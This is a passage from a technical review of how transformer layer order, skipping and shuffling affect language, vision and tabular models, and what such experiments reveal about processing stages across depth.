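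The order of layers within a block matters a great deal. Reversing four consecutive layers did far more damage to the grown models than swapping two blocks of four, even though the reversal puts only 6 pairs of layers in the wrong order, compared with 16 for the swap. Each position in a block seems to have its own role. Skipping the second layer of a block disrupts later computation most, and the third layer draws directly on nearly everything before it. The conventional model has almost the opposite weakness. It still works fairly well when its later layers run in reverse, but not when large blocks are moved.

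The reversals also test reordering on boundaries whose location is known, which the experiments on ordinary language models do not. Reversing four layers damaged the MIDAS model most when they were the last two of one block and the first two of the next, so reordering can reveal a boundary between layers of identical design. But these boundaries separate repetitions of a similar cycle, so the result doesn't show that reordering would reveal a boundary between two different kinds of computation.

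Growing a model also changes where its predictions form. Measured with a tuned lens, the conventional model reached its final accuracy on variable assignment by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. A stage boundary based on where the prediction settles would therefore fall at different depths in models that predict text equally well.

### Training with shuffled layers

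In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) trained models to work with their layers in any order. They fine-tuned two pretrained 12-layer vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B, putting the layers in a new random order for every batch of images. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five networks. Guessing would score 0.1% on ImageNet and 1% on CIFAR-100.

| Model and images | Fine-tuning | Original order | Random order |
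|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Ordinary | 82.6 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Shuffled | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Ordinary | 81.2 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Shuffled | 76.6 | 66.6 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 89.6 | 0.6 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | Shuffled | 64.4 | 54.3 |
| DeiT-B, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 87.3 | 0.5 |
| DeiT-B, CIFAR-100 | Shuffled | 75.0 | 65.0 |

The collapse of the ordinary models is consistent with the evidence that middle layers tolerate reordering. A random order of all 12 layers keeps the first layer in place only one time in twelve, and vision transformers depend heavily on that layer, whereas Sun and colleagues shuffled only the middle layers of Llama 2.

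Training with shuffled layers lowers accuracy even in the original order, but it makes almost any order usable. Each layer adds less to the output when it runs far from its original position, so the layers are not interchangeable, and the model tolerates misplaced ones partly because they contribute less. A swap may be harmless for the same reason. The cosine similarities that Lad and colleagues measured would not show this, because they ignore length. However, the ordinary vision transformers showed no such reduction, so there is no particular reason to expect it in language models trained without shuffling.

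The layers can apparently get their position from their input. Giving each layer its current position raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy with layers in random order by less than one point and lowered DeiT-B's by about the same amount. In another variant, a small classifier attached to each layer identified the layer's current position 99.99% of the time, although that model had been trained to make this possible.

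Freiberger and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with LayerDrop, which skips random layers during training. The model still reached 70 to 80% accuracy when it ran only nine of its 12 layers in their original order, but it failed when the layers ran in random order. Training a model to tolerate missing layers therefore doesn't necessarily make it tolerate reordered ones. This is some evidence that dropout doesn't explain why GPT-2 tolerates swapping its last two layers, although shuffling a whole model is a much harsher test.

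*Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that draws its layers from a shared library and selects their order at run time. On sudoku and maze problems, different orders carry out different solution strategies, and the researchers can impose a strategy by controlling the order. So even if a model can run its layers in many orders, what it computes may still depend on the order.

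### Models that predict from tables

*Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) repeats the language-model experiments on six tabular foundation models. These models take a table in which only some rows have labels, such as whether a customer left a bank, and predict the missing labels without changing their weights. The models have 2 million to 27 million parameters, and the main experiments cover 49 datasets, each with two possible labels.

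In the tabular models, skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, and skipping a middle or late one did little or none. Swapping layers did more harm than results from language models would suggest, especially in TabPFN(v2). In the middle of a language model, a swap does less damage than the matching deletion. If the tabular models reverse that ranking, a misplaced layer harms their output more than a missing one, which would be evidence against a common format that every middle layer can use.

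Rezaei Balef and colleagues suggest that neighbouring layers have adapted closely to each other, or that a swap is harder to repair because it disturbs two layers at once. The second explanation doesn't account for the contrast with language models, because a swap disturbs two layers there too. A difference in design might explain it. Four of the six models, including TabPFN(v2), normalize the residual stream itself after each attention or MLP step, while most language models normalize only the input to each layer. The comparison also relies on earlier papers that measured damage differently, so the sensitivities aren't on a common scale.

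Four of the models contain clear blocks of layers with similar representations. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer to see when a prediction becomes available. The decoder is the part that normally turns the final representation into a label. They then adapted the four stages as follows.

| Stage in language models | Stage in tabular models | Evidence in tabular models |
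|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Latent mapping | Early predictions are poor, and skipping a layer does great damage |
| Feature engineering | Feature engineering and labeling | The separately trained decoders improve rapidly |
| Prediction ensembling | Prediction ensembling | Those decoders have levelled off, but the original decoder still improves |
| Residual calibration | Prediction calibration | Both decoders rank rows well, but confidence and the choice of label still change |

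The stages also fall at different depths than in language models, because a good prediction is available early and the middle layers are more redundant. Prediction ensembling is clear in only two models, TabPFN(v2) and TabPFN(2.5). The evidence for it is that a newly trained decoder can extract the answer from earlier layers than the original decoder can, which suggests a change of format at least as much as an ensemble. None of the boundaries between stages was determined from the layer swaps.

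The first and last layers of these models help to explain why those layers are sensitive in language models. TabICL and LimiX-2M, which process the table more thoroughly before the main stack begins, tolerate the loss of early layers better than the other models. This supports the view that the first layer extends the embedding, since it matters less when another component has already converted the input. The last layer matters little for choosing between labels, but the TabPFN models need it to predict a number. Rezaei Balef and colleagues suggest this is because the decoder must then distinguish up to 5,000 ranges of values.

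They also trained a small model that runs one layer six times. It performed almost as well as a model with six different layers and five times as many parameters, while a model that ran one layer only once did clearly worse. Swapping two passes of the looped model would change nothing, because all six use the same weights. The computation could still go through stages, since each pass receives a different residual stream.

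### Sizes and types tested

The experiments that change the order of layers cover a narrower range than those that delete them.

| Type of model | Largest model reordered | Moves tested |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional language models | About 8 billion parameters | Adjacent swaps up to 8 billion; reversed or shuffled middles at about 7 billion; block swaps up to 1.7 billion |
| BERT, a language encoder | 24 layers | Reversed or shuffled middle |
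| Grown language models | 1.7 billion parameters | Block swaps and four-layer reversals |
| Vision transformers | 12 layers | Random order of the whole stack |
| Tabular models | 27 million parameters | Adjacent swaps |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 tolerates layer deletion much as its smaller versions do, so large models may also tolerate swaps. However, LayerDrop shows that a model's tolerance for deletion does not guarantee that it will tolerate swaps.

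The table also contains no mixture-of-experts model, a design common among large models in which each token uses only a few of many alternative MLPs. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) reports a related experiment, which compares one designed order of attention, MLP and other components with 21 random orders of the same components, at 2 billion parameters. The model with the designed order finished training about 1.8 standard deviations better than the average of the models with random orders. Each model had its order from the start of training, so the result doesn't show whether a trained mixture-of-experts model would still work after its layers were swapped.

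### Mix, compress and refine

Researchers have also studied larger models without moving their layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters and divided their depth into three phases. In the first, which covers about the first 20%, attention mixes information broadly. The second begins when massive activations and attention sinks appear, compressing the representation, and ends at about 85%. In the third, the lengths of the token vectors become more equal and attention focuses on a few specific positions.

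Compression here means that most of the vectors' total squared length lies along one direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with the first. The share of the total along the main direction, p₁, then satisfies:

p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

Suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and 999 other tokens have vectors of length 1. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 999, so p₁ is at least 0.999 even if α is zero. One huge vector can make the whole set look compressed, however the other 999 are arranged. The start of the second phase is therefore a sharp change in one token's vector, and evidence about the remaining tokens must come from other measurements. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report some, including that classifiers work best on representations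 from 25 to 75% of the depth.

| Division | Early boundary | Boundary near the middle | Late boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | No fixed depth | About 50% | About 90% |
| Beginning, middle and end | After the first few layers | None | Before the last one or two layers |
| Mix, compress and refine | Up to about 20% | None | About 85% |

The late boundaries of the first and third divisions agree best. In a 24-layer model they are only one or two layers apart, although one comes from neuron types and the other from vector lengths and attention. Swaps don't confirm either boundary, since the damaging swap of Pythia's last two layers falls inside both the final phase and the final stage.

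Near the midpoint, the two groups disagree mostly about what counts as a boundary. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the vectors of ordinary tokens start to lengthen at 40 to 60% of the model's depth, and that in sufficiently large models, logit-lens accuracy on multiple-choice questions begins to rise at about the same point. Lad and colleagues place the start of prediction ensembling there. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't mark a new phase there, because the first token's massive activations neither appear nor disappear at that depth.

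Lad and colleagues describe early attention as local and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe it as broad, but a single head's attention can be both. Suppose a head at position 500 spreads 20% of its attention evenly over the last five positions and 80% evenly over the remaining 495. The five nearest positions receive 20 times their equal share, yet the head's mixing score is about 0.93, where 1 means perfectly even attention. Joining word fragments and mixing information more widely could therefore happen in the same layers. If so, the two early boundaries need not fall at the same layer, because a model could finish joining most fragments while it was still mixing.

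Kumar and Srinivasan (2025), in *SHISHULM*, cite both schemes as reasons to expect later layers to need less attention. They trained models at five sizes, from 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with no attention in roughly the top third of the layers, and added MLPs to keep the number of parameters about the same. Perplexity stayed within about 1% of the ordinary models' at every size. A model trained without late attention heads can therefore predict text about as well, though late heads that focus on particular positions may be typical of ordinary transformers.

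The compression phase may be optional too. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) finds all three phases in a standard transformer. But it suggests that gated attention, which controls the flow of information based on the input, may reduce or remove the need for a separate compression phase. If so, the boundary at about 20% of the depth depends partly on how a model limits mixing, and models with gated attention might not have it.

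## Whether one sequence of stages fits every token and task

Proposals that divide a model into stages put each boundary at one fixed depth, such as 50% or 85% of the way through the layers. Most of the measurements behind them are averages over many tokens, which can make sharp changes look gradual or suggest a sequence that few tokens follow. Averaging can also make a layer swap look harmless when it ruins a small share of the predictions.

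### What an average can hide

Suppose that in a 12-layer model, each token's provisional prediction stays 4 nats away from the final one until a single layer closes the whole gap. Half of the predicted tokens are function words, such as "the" and "of", which settle in equal shares at layers 3, 4, 5 and 6. The other half are content words, such as nouns and verbs, which settle in equal shares at layers 7, 8, 9 and 10.

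| After layer | Function words (mean KL, nats) | Content words (mean KL, nats) | All tokens (mean KL, nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall average falls in a straight line even though every prediction changes abruptly. It reaches its halfway value at layer 6, the midpoint of the stack. By then all the function words have settled and none of the content words have begun to, so layer 6 would be a misleading choice for a single boundary.

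Averages of swap damage can similarly hide a few positions where the swap does a lot of harm. Suppose a swap causes a KL divergence of 0.01 nats at 99% of positions and 3 nats at the remaining 1%, where one layer depends on the other's output. The mean is 0.04 nats, which is below the 0.05 that Garcia counts as strong similarity. If the swap changes the top token at all of the high-damage positions and at 2% of the others, top-1 agreement is still 97%. A swap that caused a divergence of 0.04 nats at every position would have the same mean, so researchers would also need to report the damage at the worst 1% of positions to distinguish the two cases.

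### When the prediction settles for different tokens

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to follow predictions through GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They recorded the first layer at which the lens ranked the model's final prediction first. The table shows approximate averages for Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers. The facts come from MQuAKE, a dataset of factual questions, and include only answers the model got right.

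| Predicted token | Layer at which it emerges | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 16% |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 63% |
| One-token answer to a factual question | 15 | 47% |
| First token of a three-token answer | 27 | 84% |
| Second token of a three-token answer | 20 | 63% |
| Third token of a three-token answer | 12 | 38% |

Depth varies even within one answer. In "New York City", "New" is the hardest word to predict, and "City" follows easily from "New York". The three averages come from different numbers of prompts (409, 846 and 924), so some of the difference between them may come from which facts each one includes.

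The early result for determiners is weaker evidence than it seems. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens are among the ten most common tokens in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. If the lens returned "the" at every position, then every position where the model eventually predicts "the" would count as settled early. Gupta and colleagues also recorded when a token reaches the top for the last time and found the same order of word types, but a default guess that stays in place unless later layers override it would also count as early by that measure.

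A fairer test is to measure how often the top guess after layer 1 remains the model's final prediction. Common tokens do so about 20% of the time, and rare tokens almost never do. "The" makes up only 4 to 5% of the text, so always guessing "the" would probably do worse than 20%. The first layer therefore seems to use some information from the text, but most of its apparent predictions are wrong.

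The lens could also be the source of the common tokens. It adds a constant vector at each layer, which could supply each word's overall frequency even if the residual stream contained no such information. Gupta and colleagues found that the lens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does, but that can't settle the question because they trained the lens to match the final layer. In a more informative check, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead, so a description of what those layers predict depends heavily on which lens is used.

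These results make it difficult to pick one layer where the model stops building features and starts making predictions. If prediction starts at layer 16 in Pythia 6.9B, the typical determiner is already the top-ranked token by layer 5, while the first token of a three-token answer doesn't reach the top until layer 27. The late tokens are easier to reconcile with the four-stage view, since a token could start climbing the ranking at layer 16 and take 11 layers to reach the top. The early ones are harder to explain unless they are mostly default guesses.

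Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more depth for harder predictions. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* points the other way. Csordás, Manning and Potts measured how strongly each layer affects the processing of later tokens, and used these effects, e, to calculate an average depth:

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here l is the layer's number. A model that relied more on its later layers for hard problems would have a higher d on those problems. They found no increase in d as mathematics problems got harder, or as questions from MQuAKE required the model to combine more facts. They tested only 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small increase.

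The two findings can both be true because a lens shows when the answer becomes readable, while d shows which layers later tokens depend on. An easy word could become readable early even if the model ran the same computation for every word.

### Collecting the options, then choosing

Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence of two steps. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four solved examples followed by a new question. Their tasks included MMLU, with the options A, B, C and D, and a sentiment task, with the options "positive" and "negative". The permitted answers rose to the top of the provisional ranking in the first half of the model, and the models selected one of them in the second half. On MMLU, the leading letter in Pythia 6.9B changed repeatedly, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

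To test this without a lens, they copied the residual stream from a sentiment question at the position that produces the answer, and inserted it at the same layer and position while the model was answering an MMLU question. When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, so the later layers had recovered the right set of options from the MMLU prompt. When they inserted it in a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative", which made no sense as a reply to the MMLU question.

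In GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, the switch came close to the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers above everything else. In Llama 3 8B, that layer came later than the switch because "neutral" and lower-case letters were mixed in with the permitted answers.

The insertion test shows when the set of options becomes fixed, but it doesn't show that the model chooses between them later. To test that, one could copy the residual stream from an MMLU question whose answer is B into one whose answer is C. If inserting it in the middle layers still led to C, and only a later insertion led to B, the model would be fixing the options before choosing between them.

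The change in the middle of the model fits the proposed boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, and the evidence for it comes from an intervention. But the change may be specific to questions with a short list of permitted answers that the four examples make obvious. The prompt "The capital of Norway is" provides no such list, so a model might start to favour "Oslo" without first gathering a set of cities.

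Early layers may have more in common across tasks than later ones. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used CKA to compare each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when they answered quickly and when they reasoned first. The lower layers were similar in both modes, and the higher layers diverged. The study interprets this as evidence that models retrieve knowledge in lower layers and adjust their reasoning in higher ones. However, small differences between two runs can also grow from layer to layer even if the layers do the same kind of work in both.

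### What a layer stores for later tokens

Before a model writes an answer, it processes the whole prompt in one pass. At each layer, attention stores vectors called keys and values for every prompt token, and the model uses them when it generates later tokens. At a given position, a layer can therefore help predict the next token or prepare information that later positions will use. Ordinary swaps and deletions change a layer at every position, so they disturb both functions.

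Csordás and colleagues isolated a layer's effect on later positions in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Using ten mathematics problems, they skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured how much the other layers' contributions changed after that position. They recorded the largest change over all positions and problems instead of the average, so that they would still detect a layer that matters only occasionally.

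Skipping any layer in the second half of the model, except a few at the very top, barely affected later positions. But layers in the second half mattered about as much as earlier ones for the prediction at the current position. One would expect this if the first half builds features that other tokens can use, and the second half turns them into a prediction for one position.

Layers near the top must have less influence on later tokens in any case, because fewer layers remain in which those tokens could use their output. That should cause a gradual decline, but the drop comes around the middle, when about 40 layers remain. This experiment is therefore better evidence for a boundary at the midpoint than the damage from adjacent swaps is, and it doesn't depend on when individual predictions settle.

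Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, compared skipping a layer throughout with skipping it only while the model reads the prompt. In the second case, the layer works normally once the model starts to write. Any effect on later tokens must then come through what the prompt left behind. They measured the relative change in what each later layer adds to the residual stream:

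D = ‖normal contribution − altered contribution‖ / ‖normal contribution‖

A value of 0.5 means the contribution changed by half its normal length. In all five models, skipping interior layers disturbed later layers more than skipping the outermost layers did.

| Model | Layers that cause the largest disturbance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | A fairly narrow band in the interior |
| Qwen3-8B | The middle layers |
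| Qwen3-14B | A broader band in the interior |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Intermediate layers |
| Gemma 3 12B | Several interior regions, with more variation between layers |

Skipping a layer only during the prompt also showed that interior layers matter, which suggests that they store information for later use as well as contributing to the current prediction. Zhang and colleagues present these results as heatmaps without reporting accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the harm from a full skip comes from skipping the layer during the prompt. They do report accuracy for removing individual attention heads, but those tests don't separate reading information from writing it.

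In their prompt-only test, the pass over the prompt also produces the first token of the answer, so skipping a layer there can change how the answer begins. If it does, part of the later disturbance comes from the new text rather than the stored vectors. Using the same text in both runs, as Csordás and colleagues did, avoids this problem. A third condition, skipping the layer only while the model writes, would more directly measure the layer's work on the current tokens.

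Researchers could apply the same approach to swaps by swapping two layers only while the model processes the prompt, or only afterwards. If the order of two middle layers mattered mainly for stored information, a test of the current prediction could miss most of the damage from swapping them.

### Fixed text and free generation

Most swap studies measure predictions on existing text, where mistakes can't build up as they do when a model generates its own. An altered model could therefore predict existing text well and still fail to solve a problem.

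In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU in three ways. Two tests compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, and the third required the model to write its answer. In the probability tests, only removing the earliest layers did much damage. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and later layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

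They also conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on early layers and reasoning on later ones. Much of this contrast could come from how they scored the tasks. They used probabilities to score HellaSwag and a task of looking up stored pairs, and the early layers mattered most on both. On GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B could lower accuracy by 50 percentage points or more.

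Song and colleagues also used probability to score MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, which helps to separate the effect of the task from that of the scoring. Removing middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on MathQA, unlike on HellaSwag, but the largest drop for any layer was about 6 points by the standard measure, far less than the drops on GSM8K. Both the task and the scoring therefore seem to matter.

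#### Right answers that fall behind

A model can fail to write an answer that it would still pick from a list. Suppose that after "The capital of Norway is", a damaged model gives "the" a probability of 0.35, "a" 0.30, "Oslo" 0.20 and "Bergen" 0.05. If it always writes the most probable token, it will write "the", but it will still pass a multiple-choice test between Oslo and Bergen because Oslo has the higher probability.

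Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found many such cases after removing half of the individual weights in Qwen3-8B. Among questions that the original model could answer in both formats, the damaged model could still choose the right answer but no longer write it for 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In cases like these, the first token of the right answer had typically fallen from first place to third or fourth. When they sampled ten answers to each question, at least one was right for 56.3% of questions, almost the same as before the damage (57.0%).

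These percentages come from removing scattered weights, so they don't carry over to removing or swapping layers, though the mechanism probably does. Top-1 agreement would drop if the top token fell to third place, but a model with swapped layers could keep its HellaSwag score while losing much of its ability to write correct answers.

#### When one token is enough

Accumulating errors can't explain all the damage in free generation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested them on generating mathematical solutions, code and news summaries. Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming, and the depth of these layers varied between models and tasks. Summary quality stayed largely stable, except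 when the removal made the text degenerate altogether. Having to generate text therefore doesn't by itself make a task fragile, perhaps because a good summary can be worded in many ways.

They then gave the models 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and looked only at the first token of the answer, so the models had no earlier mistakes of their own to build on. Removing layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still greatly reduced accuracy. Largely the same layers lowered its GSM8K score when removed. Some of the loss on GSM8K must therefore come from worse arithmetic at individual tokens. Sun and colleagues' parallel experiment with an altered Llama 2 also suggested this.

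Other failures were just as specific. Removing layer 23 of the Qwen model sharply increased the number of unmatched parentheses in its code. Removing layer 24 of Mistral made it ramble after a valid answer, which raised measures of repetition but didn't lower its scores.

Results of sums and closing parentheses make up a small share of ordinary text, so removing a middle layer could ruin the model's arithmetic while barely changing its mean KL divergence over a million tokens. Shrestha and colleagues deleted layers but didn't swap them, so it remains unknown whether arithmetic depends on the order of the middle layers or only on their presence. Running the same 200 sums after each adjacent swap would test this with little compute.
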